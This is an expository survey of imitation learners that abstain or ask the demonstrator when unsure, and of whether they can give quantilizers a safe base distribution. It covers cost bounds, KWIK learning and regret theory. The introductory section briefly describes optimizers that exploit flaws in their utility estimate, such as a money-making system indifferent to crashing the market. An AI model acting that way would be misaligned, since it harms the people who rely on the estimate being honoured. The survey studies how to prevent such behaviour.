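# Imitation learners that abstain or ask the demonstrator when unsure, and whether they can supply a safe base for a quantilizer

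## Demonstrators, imitators and what a quantilizer needs

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by copying a demonstrator, a person or trusted program that can already do the task. A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability, given everything that has happened so far, and the policy the program learns is called the imitator. Imitation learning suits tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to score, such as driving a car. In its simplest form, behavioral cloning, the program learns from recorded examples to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation.

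Imitation is harder than labelling photographs because an imitator's actions change what it sees next. A small error can carry it into a situation the demonstrator never entered, where its training is of little use and another error is more likely. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, cite a result by Ross and Bagnell on how these errors compound. If an imitator errs with probability ε per action in the demonstrator's own situations, the result guarantees only that its expected number of errors over an episode of T steps is at most T²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, that bound is 10 errors, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

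Most imitators act at every step, however unsure they are of what the demonstrator would do. A conservative imitator acts only when it is confident that the demonstrator might act the same way. Otherwise it either queries, handing the choice to the demonstrator and learning from what the demonstrator does, or abstains, giving no output. While a human is standing by, an imitator that abstains can leave the step to that human. Without one, abstaining can be very different from querying. A language model that declines to answer leaves its user without an answer, but a car that gives no steering command on a motorway keeps moving, so giving no command is also an action, and possibly one that the demonstrator would never have taken.

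### The quantilizer and its cost bound

One reason to want such an imitator is that it might supply what a quantilizer needs. Quantilizers are a proposal for making powerful optimizers less dangerous. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed and named them in a paper, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes its results. An agent that picks the single action with the highest estimated utility will exploit whatever the estimate leaves out. The paper's example is a system told to make money on the stock market that is indifferent to whether it crashes the market in the process. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely the human is to take them. It ranks these actions by estimated utility and picks at random from the best fraction q.

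*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the exact rule. The quantilizer goes down the ranking from the top until the actions it has included hold at least a share q of the base probability. Each included action gets its base probability divided by q, except the last one, which gets whatever probability remains to make the total 1. All other actions get 0. With q = 1 the agent is a plain imitator, and as q shrinks towards 0 it comes closer to always choosing the best action that the base distribution allows.

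Write D(a) for the demonstrator's probability of action a, Q(a) for the quantilizer's, and c(a) for the harm that a does, a number that is never negative. If D is the base distribution, the cost bound takes three lines:

1. Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a, by the rule above.
2. Multiplying by c(a) and adding over all actions gives Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).
3. So the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the demonstrator's.

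A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has an expected cost at most ten times that of letting the human act, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. This bound is attractive because nobody has to know c. It holds for every cost function, including those no designer thought of, provided the human's ordinary behavior rarely incurs the cost.

The guarantee does require that c is never negative. Carey splits the designer's true goal into the part written down and a hidden part, and shows that the guarantee holds when the hidden part is bounded above but fails otherwise. The human may habitually do something with a large hidden benefit that makes up for a hidden harm elsewhere. The utility estimate includes neither, so the quantilizer may drop the beneficial action and keep the harmful one.

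Within those limits, quantilizing also gets an agent the most estimated utility. Suppose the agent may raise no action's probability by more than a factor t. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the agent then does best by raising the probabilities of the top actions by the full factor t and giving the others zero probability, which is quantilizing with q = 1/t.

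MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where quantilizers behave poorly. Line 1 shows part of the reason. An agent that quantilizes each step separately can multiply the probability of a particular sequence of n actions by (1/q)ⁿ, which is ten billion for ten steps and q = 0.1. The bound is most useful when the agent draws a whole plan at once, so the base distribution has to be over plans.

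### When the base distribution is learned

All of this assumes that D is known. In practice we have only a record of what the human did, not the human's probabilities, and Carey names this as one of two sources of error that may break the theoretical guarantee in experiments. The base distribution is therefore the imitator's, M(a), and line 1 becomes Q(a) ≤ M(a)/q, which does not bound Q(a) in terms of the human's probabilities.

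A ratio bound reconnects the two. It requires a constant C such that M(a) ≤ C·D(a) for every action a. Then Q(a) ≤ C·D(a)/q, and by the same three-line derivation, the expected cost is at most C/q times the human's. With C = 2 and q = 0.1, the factor rises from 10 to 20, which a designer could accept.

Accuracy on average is not enough for an imitator to supply C. Suppose the human never takes a certain harmful action, but the imitator takes it with probability 0.01 and otherwise copies the human's probabilities, each scaled down by 1%. This is an excellent imitator by most standards, since it departs from the human one time in a hundred. But if the utility estimate ranks the harmful action near the top, a 0.1-quantilizer takes it with probability 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, and a 0.01-quantilizer takes it every time. Over the true D, neither would ever take it. No finite C exists here, and under Carey's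 version of Taylor's optimality theorem, a strategy that gives any probability to an action the demonstrator never takes has no limit on its possible loss.

If the estimate ranks the action highly, that is also a result of selection rather than bad luck. A quantilizer favors actions with high scores, so it discards the imitator's mistakes that look bad and makes the ones that look good more likely.

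The bound M(a) ≤ C·D(a) only limits how much the imitator can overstate the human's probability of an action. If the imitator gives an action less probability than the human does, or none, the bound still holds, and the worst result is a less useful agent. But if M and D both sum to 1, an imitator that puts too little probability on one action must put too much on another, so M(a) ≤ D(a) can hold for every a only if M and D are identical. An imperfect imitator can therefore reach C = 1 only with a sub-distribution, whose probabilities sum to less than 1. The remainder is the probability of querying or abstaining.

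Suppose the human chooses among three plans with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a cautious imitator gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, leaving 0.2 unassigned. What becomes of that 0.2 depends on who is there:

| What happens to the missing 0.2 | Resulting probabilities of the three plans | Largest ratio to the human's |
|---|---|---|
| The human chooses | 0.5, 0.36, 0.14 | 1.2 |
| The imitator draws again until it gets a plan | 0.5, 0.375, 0.125 | 1.25 |
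| Nothing happens | 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 1, but "nothing" has probability 0.2 |

The gap between the first two rows is small here because the imitator is seldom unsure. In general, if the missing probability is θ and the imitator starts with no plan above the human's probability, a query raises no plan above 1 + θ times the human's probability, while redrawing can raise a plan to 1/(1 − θ) times it. For an imitator that is unsure nine times in ten, the factors are 1.9 and 10. The third row has the best ratio for the plans themselves, but it is only as safe as doing nothing, which depends on the task. If the human never does nothing, the ratio bound doesn't cover that risk.

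If the base distribution covers plans of a thousand steps, an imitator that overstates the probability of each step by 1% can overstate the probability of a whole plan by a factor of 1.01 to the thousandth power, or about 21,000. A ratio bound for single steps is therefore weak evidence of one for whole plans. Understating probabilities is safe, but it can leave the quantilizer with nothing worth choosing. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a program that can solve a Sudoku, but not the way a person would. Its imitation of the person seldom produces a correct grid, and a quantilizer over that imitation can raise the chance of one by a factor of at most 1/q.

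### Why ordinary training controls the opposite direction

The usual way to measure how far one probability distribution lies from another is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For distributions A and B it is

KL(A‖B) = Σ A(a) · log( A(a) / B(a) ),

the average of the logarithm of the ratio between them, with A supplying the weights. Because only A supplies the weights, swapping the two changes the answer. The divergence is infinite when A allows something that B rules out, and can be quite small when B allows something that A rules out.

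Ordinary training penalizes the imitator by −log M(a) for each action a in the demonstrator's record. Averaged over the demonstrator's behavior, this penalty equals KL(D‖M), the divergence from demonstrator to imitator, plus a constant that the imitator cannot affect, so training reduces that divergence. It penalizes the imitator heavily for ruling out something the demonstrator does, but only slightly for allowing something the demonstrator never does, because that action never appears in the record. In the example with the harmful action, KL(D‖M) is −log 0.99, about 0.01, while KL(M‖D) is infinite.

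With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this would not matter, because KL(D‖M) is 0 only when M equals D, and every other measure of distance is then 0 too. The problem arises because all real training stops when KL(D‖M) is small but not 0.

Reversing the divergence to KL(M‖D) helps only partly. If the human takes the harmful action once in a million times instead of never, and the imitator takes it once in a hundred, KL(M‖D) is only about 0.08, even though the imitator overstates the action's probability ten thousand times over. An average of log ratios can be small even when one ratio is enormous, provided the action is rare enough. Because a quantilizer can select those rare actions, the quantity it needs is the largest ratio, not the average.

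*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* places the KL divergence and the largest probability ratio in one family, the Rényi divergences, indexed by a number α. At α = 1 the family gives the KL divergence, and as α goes to infinity it gives the logarithm of the largest ratio. An agent that maximizes a score minus a penalty on the largest ratio to its base distribution is a quantilizer. If the penalty is on the KL divergence instead, the agent multiplies each base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, so a high enough score can outweigh any degree of human reluctance. For an imitator, then, a theorem about KL divergence, even in the right direction, does not by itself bound the ratio. Cohen and colleagues, whose Bayesian imitator is designed to underestimate the demonstrator's probabilities, prove one bound on KL(M‖D) and a separate one on the probability of events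 that would be unlikely under the demonstrator.

### Early statements of the problem

The idea of a predictor that abstains when unsure is older than its use with quantilizers. In the alignment literature it goes back at least to a 2014 research agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI, which called the problem inductive ambiguity identification. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) adopted the name and illustrated the problem with an old parable about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. In the parable, the network did suspiciously well because all the photographs of Soviet tanks came from a sunny day and all those of American tanks from a cloudy one, so it had learned to measure brightness. A better system would have detected that the training set contained no Soviet tanks under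 cloud and asked how to classify them.

The same list of eight open problems also covers the other two parts of this question, robust human imitation and mild optimization. Taylor and colleagues present robust human imitation as the logical conclusion of ambiguity identification. If a system should consult a trusted human when unsure, perhaps "do what that human would have done" could be its whole objective. They discuss quantilizers under mild optimization, and say the main problem is finding a measure over actions such that a random draw is safe and a draw from the top 1% still solves the task. The agenda suggests extending quantilizers to cases where the measure is hard to specify, but it does not propose an imitator that abstains or asks when unsure as that measure.

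Taylor's *Reliable prediction*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, comes closest to the problem in the form used here. It describes a hypothetical system, powerful but not especially reliable, that predicts a person's answers to yes-or-no questions. The designers want to use its predictions where they are good, and want it to abstain elsewhere so that they can collect the person's real answer as training data. Taylor argues that the guarantees of standard learning theory are too weak when test data may not resemble the training data and one mistaken prediction can cause a catastrophe. Letting the learner choose its own questions does not solve the problem either, since it may pick strange ones that teach it little. Taylor's best candidate is KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which every prediction must be accurate to within a set error but the learner may sometimes say that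 it does not know.

MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a talk at the 2016 EA Global conference, added a Bayesian version. It starts from a "grain of truth" assumption that the learner's prior gives every hypothesis at least 1/k of the probability that the true prior gives it. This is a ratio bound, but it limits how far the learner can understate probabilities, not how far it can overstate them. It caps the divergence from truth to learner at log k, yet the learner can still put the rest of its belief on things that are false. Getting from such an assumption to a cap on overstatement takes an extra mechanism, and the obvious one is withholding probability.

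### What proofs and experiments can establish

Taylor and colleagues wanted unusually strict guarantees, such as a system that makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. They rejected conformal prediction, which outputs a set of candidate answers containing the right one about 95% of the time, partly because a single error could be too many. Only a proof can provide such a strict guarantee, and proofs depend on assumptions. The recurring assumption is realizability, which means that the true demonstrator is among the models the learner considers. This assumption can fail without the learner detecting it, because its models may agree even when they are all wrong.

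Experiments do not need the assumption, but they measure typical behavior, while a ratio bound concerns the rarest actions. If an imitator takes no harmful action in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its rate of harmful actions is below roughly 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a harmful action, under the conditions the system will meet in use. A 0.1-quantilizer may then multiply the remaining rate by ten.

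Carey trained quantilizers on human play in three simulated tasks with a flawed reward: a car between two hills, a hopping robot and video pinball. In all three, they did better by the true objective than agents trained to maximize the flawed reward. They clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Pinball was the only task where the cost guarantee applied. The pinball result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem gives a lower bound on performance, not a guarantee of improvement on the human, and because the networks had only 380 recorded games from which to approximate the base distribution.

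## Learners that must be accurate or say they do not know

KWIK learning, Taylor's best candidate for a predictor that abstains when unsure, comes from research on exploration rather than safety. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) defined it in *Knows What It Knows* to make explicit a feature shared by several efficient algorithms for reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error). These algorithms track which parts of their environment they have estimated accurately and steer the agent towards the rest.

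"Knows What It Knows" opens with an agent looking for the cheapest route through a small road network. The cost of each road is a weighted sum of three known features, but the agent does not know the weights. After driving one route, it has learned that a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and a road with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. Ordinary regression might choose weights of 1, 1 and 1, which fit the data perfectly, but the true weights are 1, 2 and 0. With the wrong weights, the route already driven looks cheapest, so the agent keeps driving it and never finds the better one. A KWIK learner instead works out which costs the data determine. A road with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 3 − 1 = 2, because its features are the difference between those of the two roads already seen. The data do not determine the cost of a road with features (0, 0, 1), so the learner says "I don't know".

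### The KWIK protocol

The learner starts with a set H of hypotheses, each a function from inputs to outputs, and two tolerances, ε and δ. The environment picks one hypothesis as the truth. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The environment chooses an input, possibly the one most likely to make the learner fail.
2. The learner either predicts the output or answers "I don't know".
3. A prediction must lie within ε of the true output. A single prediction outside that range makes the whole run a failure.
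4. After "I don't know", the learner observes the output, sometimes with noise. After a prediction it observes nothing.

The probability of a failed run must be at most δ. The number of "I don't know" answers must stay within a bound B(ε, δ), ideally at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size parameters of H. Li and colleagues require this bound to hold even if the truth is not in H, though accuracy is then no longer guaranteed. A learner with the wrong hypotheses may therefore stop saying "I don't know" within the bound and keep making wrong predictions.

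For an imitator, the input is the situation, and the output is the demonstrator's probability of taking some action in it. Saying "I don't know" means querying the demonstrator. The demonstrator responds by acting, not by reporting a probability, so the observation is 1 if the demonstrator takes that action and 0 otherwise. The definition allows this kind of noise. Its allowance for worst-case inputs also suits imitation, because an imitator's own actions can lead it into situations unlike those in its training data.

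KWIK combines parts of two older models of learning. In the PAC ("probably approximately correct") model, the learner gets labelled examples from a fixed distribution and must then predict accurately on new inputs from the same distribution. In the mistake-bound model, an adversary chooses the inputs and the learner has to predict every time. The guarantee limits the total number of mistakes but not when they happen, so the last mistake may come after years of accurate predictions. KWIK takes its ban on mistakes from PAC and its adversarial inputs from the mistake-bound model, and to meet both conditions the learner must query when it is unsure. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as the case where the penalty is infinite for a wrong prediction and finite for an abstention.

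### How many queries simple problems take

If H is finite and there is no noise, the enumeration algorithm is enough. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the observations so far. If they all predict the same output for the next input, it returns that prediction. Otherwise it returns "I don't know", observes the true output and removes the hypotheses that got it wrong. Each query removes at least one hypothesis, so there can be at most |H| − 1 queries, where |H| is the number of hypotheses.

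Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar that has n regular patrons. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another particular patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner has to predict from the guest list whether there will be a fight. Memorizing the outcome for every possible list could take 2ⁿ queries, or 1,024 for ten patrons. Enumeration needs fewer than 90, because there are only 90 ways to choose an instigator and a peacemaker. The number of queries can be finite even when the set of hypotheses is infinite. Predicting the distance to an unknown point on a plane takes three queries, and learning a noiseless linear function of d features, like the road costs above, takes d.

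Noise increases the number of times a learner must say "I don't know." In the simplest noisy problem, the learner must predict the probability that a biased coin lands heads. To get within ε of that probability with at most a δ chance of failure, it says "I don't know" for the first (1/2ε²)·ln(2/δ) tosses and from then on predicts the share of heads it observed. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this takes about 18,400 tosses. Lowering δ to one in a million raises the number only to about 72,500, but lowering ε to 0.001 while keeping δ at 0.05 raises it to 1.8 million.

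For a linear function of d features with noisy observations, the bound is d³/ε⁴, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten features and ε = 0.1, the bound is 10 million, and halving ε multiplies it by 16. The algorithm predicts only when it has seen enough inputs close to the new one and those inputs suit a least-squares estimate.

An imitator may also have to choose among k candidate models of a demonstrator who acts partly at random. Plain enumeration then fails, because one odd action cannot rule out a model that allows for it. Li and colleagues describe a noisy version that compares the candidates two at a time. It predicts the average when their predictions are close and asks the demonstrator when they are far apart. After each query it adds to a running total of each candidate's squared errors, and after enough disagreements it drops the candidate with the larger total. The number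 of queries is of order (k/ε²)·ln(k/δ). For 1,000 candidates with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 100 million up to a constant factor, compared with at most 999 if the candidates are deterministic.

### Why mistakes are cheaper than queries

Even 999 queries is far more than a learner needs if it is allowed to make mistakes. The halving algorithm always predicts what the majority of the remaining hypotheses predict. When it is wrong, so are at least half of those hypotheses, and it discards them. Starting from 1,000 hypotheses, it therefore makes at most nine mistakes.

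No KWIK algorithm can close this gap in general. Suppose a person supervises a machine that can be in 1,000 situations and stops it in exactly one of them. The learner starts with 1,000 hypotheses about which situation that is. Each time the learner asks and the person lets the machine run, the learner can rule out only one hypothesis, so it may need 999 queries before it is certain. A learner that always predicts "let it run" makes only one mistake, which looks nearly perfect if we count mistakes, but that mistake comes in the one situation where the person would have stopped the machine.

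Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010), give the same structure for strings of n bits, where a KWIK learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 "don't know" answers and a mistake-bound learner needs one mistake. They also show that no KWIK learner can guarantee fewer than |H| − 1 "don't know" answers, where |H| is the number of hypotheses, if in every group of two or more hypotheses some input separates exactly one from all the others. Ordinary sets of hypotheses meet this condition, including rules of the form "yes up to some threshold, no above it". If inputs arrived in a convenient order, binary search would find one of 1,000 thresholds in about ten questions, but an adversary can order them so that each answer removes only one candidate.

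### What a few mistakes buy

The most obvious relaxation is to allow a small number of mistakes, and Sayedi and colleagues start by allowing one. On each new input, their learner counts the remaining hypotheses that make the minority prediction. If there are fewer than √|H|, it predicts what the majority predicts; otherwise it says "I don't know". Each "I don't know" then removes at least √|H| hypotheses, so the learner says it at most √|H| times before its first mistake. A mistake leaves fewer than √|H| hypotheses, and plain enumeration can finish from there. The learner therefore says "I don't know" at most 2√|H| times in total, and adjusting the threshold along the way lowers this bound to about √(2|H|).

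The problem is equivalent to an old puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with only a few eggs to break. With k mistakes allowed, the bound is (k + 1)·|H|^(1/(k+1)). For 1,000 hypotheses and one mistake this gives about 63, which the adjusted threshold lowers to about 45. The table shows the lowest of these limits for each budget, with enumeration supplying the first row and the halving algorithm the last:

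| Mistakes allowed | "Don't know" answers, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999 |
| 1 | about 45 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 9 | 0 (the halving algorithm) |

Allowing the first mistake reduces the number of "I don't know" answers by far the most. The general algorithm must check every hypothesis, which soon becomes impractical, but Sayedi and colleagues also give fast algorithms for particular problems. One problem is learning a rule of the form "yes if any of certain signs is present", given n possible signs and no information about which ones matter. The standard method may make n mistakes. Theirs answers "I don't know" when an input contains exactly one sign whose relevance is still unknown, and "yes" when it contains two or more. If that "yes" is wrong, the method can rule out at least two signs, so it makes at most n/2 mistakes. Its mistakes and "I don't know" answers together never exceed n.

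Li and colleagues had asked whether some measure of a hypothesis class could determine its KWIK bound. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) gives such a measure for yes-or-no predictions. For each budget of k mistakes, the measure is the largest total number of mistakes and abstentions that an adversary can force from any deterministic learner that stays within the budget. The paper also gives an algorithm that achieves this number, so the tradeoff between mistakes and abstentions is known exactly for these problems.

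For a quantilizer, the number of mistakes is the wrong quantity to minimize, because a limit of one mistake doesn't restrict which mistake it will be, and the adversary can cause it at the worst moment. If a human can answer 999 questions and one wrong action could be a disaster, the first row of the table is still the right choice.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

KWIK's accuracy guarantee also depends on realizability, meaning that the learner's hypothesis class contains the truth. Li and colleagues left open how to learn without this assumption. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) extended the definition to learners whose hypotheses can only approximate the truth. Efficient learners of this kind still lead to efficient reinforcement learning, but learning can be substantially slower, even on simple problems.

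Zhang and Chaudhuri found a stricter limit for yes-or-no predictions. If the truth can differ from the best hypothesis on up to l inputs, then for some finite hypothesis classes, any learner that abstains only finitely often must make at least l mistakes. For example, suppose the only hypothesis is that the person always says "no", and this is true except on l inputs that could be anywhere. No finite number of questions will reveal where the exceptions are, so once the learner stops asking, an adversary choosing the inputs can present them one after another. An imitator that must never be wrong about such a person would have to keep asking forever.

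### Saving the teacher's time by exploring

*Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* (Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, 2011) combines KWIK with mistake-bound learning to reduce the number of demonstrations a teacher has to give. The agent also sees rewards and may end up better than its teacher, so this is not pure imitation. The learner may say "I don't know" a limited number of times and be wrong a limited number of times. Where it says "I don't know", the agent assumes the best possible outcome and explores to find out. Before each attempt, the agent reports how well it expects to do, and the teacher gives a demonstration only if this is clearly worse than what the teacher could achieve.

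The number of demonstrations then depends only on the mistakes that make the agent too pessimistic. Some demonstrations can save the agent many tries. For example, a teacher can show it how to open a combination lock with n binary switches, which might take the agent 2ⁿ tries on its own. In a simulated world of blocks, the agent needed demonstrations to learn when each action was possible, but learned by itself how often the actions failed.

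The saving comes from exploring where a conservative imitator would ask. This makes sense when a failed attempt only wastes time, but it is dangerous when failure can do lasting harm. Saying "I don't know" makes an agent safe only if it then hands over control.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

Work published in 2026 weakens the adversary instead of allowing a few mistakes in the worst case. It uses a model by Goel and colleagues in which "clean" inputs come from a fixed distribution and an adversary may insert any number of other inputs among them. The learner does not know which inputs are clean. It is penalized for wrong predictions on any input, but for abstentions only on clean ones. This resembles a system that should handle routine cases and pass strange ones to a person.

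A learner can do better against the weaker adversary. For example, a learner might be imitating a driver who brakes above some exact speed. An adversary who controls every input can always pick a speed between the highest known not to make the driver brake and the lowest known to do so. A learner that must predict every time can then keep making mistakes forever, and a KWIK learner would have to keep asking forever. If clean inputs come from a fixed distribution, few of them fall in this gap once it is small, so the learner can abstain there and still predict on most clean inputs.

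*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee of this kind that covers every class of finite VC dimension without requiring the learner to know the clean distribution. The VC dimension d of a class is the largest number of inputs that its hypotheses can label in every possible combination; for the braking rule it is 1. The guarantee for all such classes requires the adversary to fix its insertions in advance. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) then found the best possible trade-off in the same setting. Over T steps, a learner can keep its mistakes to order T^α and its abstentions on clean inputs to order d·T^(1−α), for any 0 ≤ α < 1, and for some classes no learner can do better. Ignoring constants, a learner with a million steps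 and d = 1 could make about 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 abstentions on clean inputs, or 10 mistakes and 100,000 such abstentions.

A learner that knows the clean distribution does far better. It can expect at most two needless abstentions over the million steps while making at most 48 mistakes. It measures how much uncertainty remains, based on the probability that fresh clean inputs could still take every combination of labels. If this measure would stay large whichever of the two labels turned out to be correct, the learner abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave the measure larger. A wrong prediction then shrinks the measure by a constant factor, which can happen only a limited number of times.

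These results apply only partly to a supervised imitator. The model does not penalize abstaining on a strange input, but each abstention takes up a person's time, so the real number of queries may come close to T. An imitator's situations also depend on its own earlier actions, so they are more like inputs chosen by an adversary that reacts to the learner. The learner that knows the clean distribution also has a guarantee against such an adversary. For learners that do not know it, Blanchard and colleagues have guarantees only for classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers, where the bound grows with the fifth power of the number of features. All of these results limit the number of mistakes but do not rule them out.

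### From additive error to a ratio bound

None of these papers discusses quantilizers, so the derivations from here on are our own. We examine whether a KWIK imitator M can satisfy M(a) ≤ C·D(a), where D is the demonstrator.

A KWIK learner can supply a safe base for a quantilizer if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. With deterministic hypotheses, the learner either predicts the demonstrator's action correctly or asks, so the imitator and demonstrator together act exactly as the demonstrator would, and C = 1. But a quantilizer is useless in this case, because the base distribution contains only one action to choose from.

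For the interesting demonstrators, those whose actions vary, KWIK guarantees only that M(a) is within ε of D(a), so the ratio M(a)/D(a) can be as large as 1 + ε/D(a). With ε = 0.01, the ratio can reach about 10,000 for an action the human takes one time in a million, and it has no upper limit for an action the human never takes.

There is a simple repair. Let the imitator subtract ε from each of its estimates and replace any negative result with zero:

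M′(a) = max(M(a) − ε, 0).

Since M(a) ≤ D(a) + ε, it follows that M′(a) ≤ D(a) for every action, which is a ratio bound with C = 1. The probabilities now sum to less than 1, and the imitator queries the demonstrator with the remaining probability. This bound holds with probability 1 − δ. In a failed run the imitator may overstate the probability of any action, so δ has to be small compared with the risk the designer wants to avoid, but δ is easy to lower.

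The repair makes the imitator less useful. M′ drops every action whose estimated probability is ε or less, and may drop actions whose true probability is as high as 2ε. If a human chooses evenly among 100 actions and the imitator's estimates are exactly right, subtracting ε = 0.01 from each estimate reduces them all to zero, so the imitator asks the human every time.

The problem is worse for whole plans, because almost every individual plan is rare. A person who makes 20 yes-or-no choices, each with even odds, has about a one-in-a-million chance of following any particular plan. An imitator that estimates plans directly would need an ε below that probability to keep any plan in the base distribution.

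Estimating one step at a time works much better. With ε = 0.01, each choice gets a probability between 0.48 and 0.5, so every 20-step plan gets between 44% and 100% of its true probability. Overstatements cannot compound, since C = 1 at every step gives C = 1 for the whole plan. However, the imitator is more likely to need to ask as plans get longer. Each step leaves 2% of the probability unassigned, so the imitator gets through 20 steps without a query about two times in three, but through a thousand steps only about once in 600 million attempts.

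The number of training queries needed depends on how the choices are related. If the 20 choices are independent, the learner has 20 coins to learn and needs about 670,000 queries to be 95% confident in all of them. If each choice may depend on all the earlier ones, there are over a million situations, and the coin-learning bound rises to about 90 billion queries.

### How many demonstrations a rare action takes

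A ratio bound requires only that the imitator never overstates an action's probability, so subtracting the same ε from every estimate is wasteful. The imitator can instead use a lower confidence bound for each action, a number that the true probability exceeds with, say, 95% confidence.

Suppose a person takes an action once in a million times in a given situation. Until the imitator has seen it, the only safe lower bound is zero. Seeing it once takes a million demonstrations on average, and having a 95% chance of seeing it takes about three million. Even then the bound is far below the truth, because a single sighting could easily be a fluke. With the standard exact bound for counts, the numbers are:

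| Times seen | Demonstrations needed, on average | 95% lower bound, as a share of the observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 5% |
| 3 | 3 million | 27% |
| 9 | 9 million | 52% |
| 30 | 30 million | 72% |
| 100 | 100 million | 84% |

So about nine million demonstrations let the imitator give the action roughly half its true probability. To do the same, coin learning with subtraction would need an ε of a quarter of a millionth and about 30 trillion queries. This is because the number of demonstrations needed grows with 1/p for a lower bound on an action of probability p, but with 1/p² for an additive estimate precise enough to be useful. A quantilizer therefore needs much less than the two-sided accuracy that KWIK requires.

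Nine million demonstrations is still more than most human demonstrators could provide, and it covers only one action in one situation. Covering a thousand situations that have nothing in common takes a thousand times as many. Requiring all the bounds to hold at once also weakens each one. For 1,000 actions, the bound after one sighting falls from 5% of the observed frequency to 0.005%. An imitator can need fewer demonstrations only by assuming that what a person does in one situation is evidence about what they do in others. A set of hypotheses expresses such an assumption, and the ratio bound then holds only if the real demonstrator is in the set.

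## Bounds on regret and catastrophe for learners that ask for help

A KWIK learner is never allowed to be wrong, so it may need to ask more questions than any person could answer. Most theory about learning from a demonstrator allows mistakes and limits the loss they cause. The usual measure is regret, the learner's total loss minus the loss that the demonstrator, or some other reference policy, would have had. A learner is "no-regret" if its average regret per step goes to zero as the number of steps grows. Most of these theorems assume that a single step can do only limited damage, although they may look closer to the quantilizer's cost bound than KWIK's accuracy guarantee does, because they concern cost directly.

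### Training the imitator on its own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger ("dataset aggregation") to stop errors from compounding. The first imitator learns from ordinary demonstrations. It then acts on its own, and the demonstrator labels every state it reaches with the action they would have taken there. A new imitator trains on the old and new data, and the cycle repeats.

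The proof treats each round as one step of an online learning problem. The loss for a round is how often the imitator disagrees with the demonstrator in the states the imitator reached. Over many rounds, a no-regret learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. At least one of its policies must do as well as the average, so that policy copies the demonstrator well in the states its own actions lead to, which behavioral cloning doesn't guarantee.

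Suppose a policy errs at rate ε in the states it visits, and the loss at each step is at most 1. Over T steps, its total loss exceeds the demonstrator's by at most uTε, where u is the most extra loss that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. With 100 steps, an error rate of one in a thousand and u = 3, the bound is 0.3, compared with 10 for behavioral cloning. But u is small only if the demonstrator can recover from the mistake. If a wrong action can cause high loss for the rest of the run, u is of order T and the bound is of order T²ε, as it is for behavioral cloning.

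DAgger also needs many labels. Its guarantee for finite data requires on the order of u²T²·log(1/δ) rounds, where δ is the chance of failure, and the demonstrator labels all T steps in each round. In the example, that comes to about 27 million labels at 95% confidence, ignoring constants. The demonstrator may take some of the actions during training, but these are chosen at random, regardless of whether the imitator is unsure. The imitator takes the rest, and its mistakes have real consequences.

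### Asking about fewer states

In *Active Imitation Learning* (Judah, Fern and colleagues, 2014), the learner chooses which states to ask about. It has a simulator that it can run freely, and a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same state. The useful questions concern states that the demonstrator would visit, but the learner doesn't know in advance which those are. If it asks wherever it is unsure, it can waste questions on other states. For example, a program learning to balance a bicycle may be very unsure what to do once the bicycle is falling, but no answer can prevent the crash.

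By the compounding bound, behavioral cloning needs an error rate of at most ε/T² to keep regret below ε. That takes about T²/ε demonstrations of T steps each, or T³/ε labels. Judah and colleagues reduce the problem to a series of ordinary active learning problems, which lowers the number of labels to order T·log(T³/ε). For 100 steps and a total regret of 1, this means about 1,400 labels instead of a million, ignoring constants. The saving depends on realizability, and the region where nearly correct policies disagree must shrink fast enough as the policies improve. The learner asks all its questions before deployment, so the finished imitator never asks for help, even in very unfamiliar situations.

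Human demonstrators are rarely so consistent. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) assumes a noisy demonstrator whose answers are random draws from a distribution over actions. The reference policy always takes the demonstrator's most likely action. The paper constructs a task of H steps in which any learner restricted to recorded demonstrations needs a number of them exponential in H. For example, a demonstrator who picks the intended action five times in eight follows the intended path for 20 steps only about once in 12,000 attempts, so the recordings seldom show what to do in later steps.

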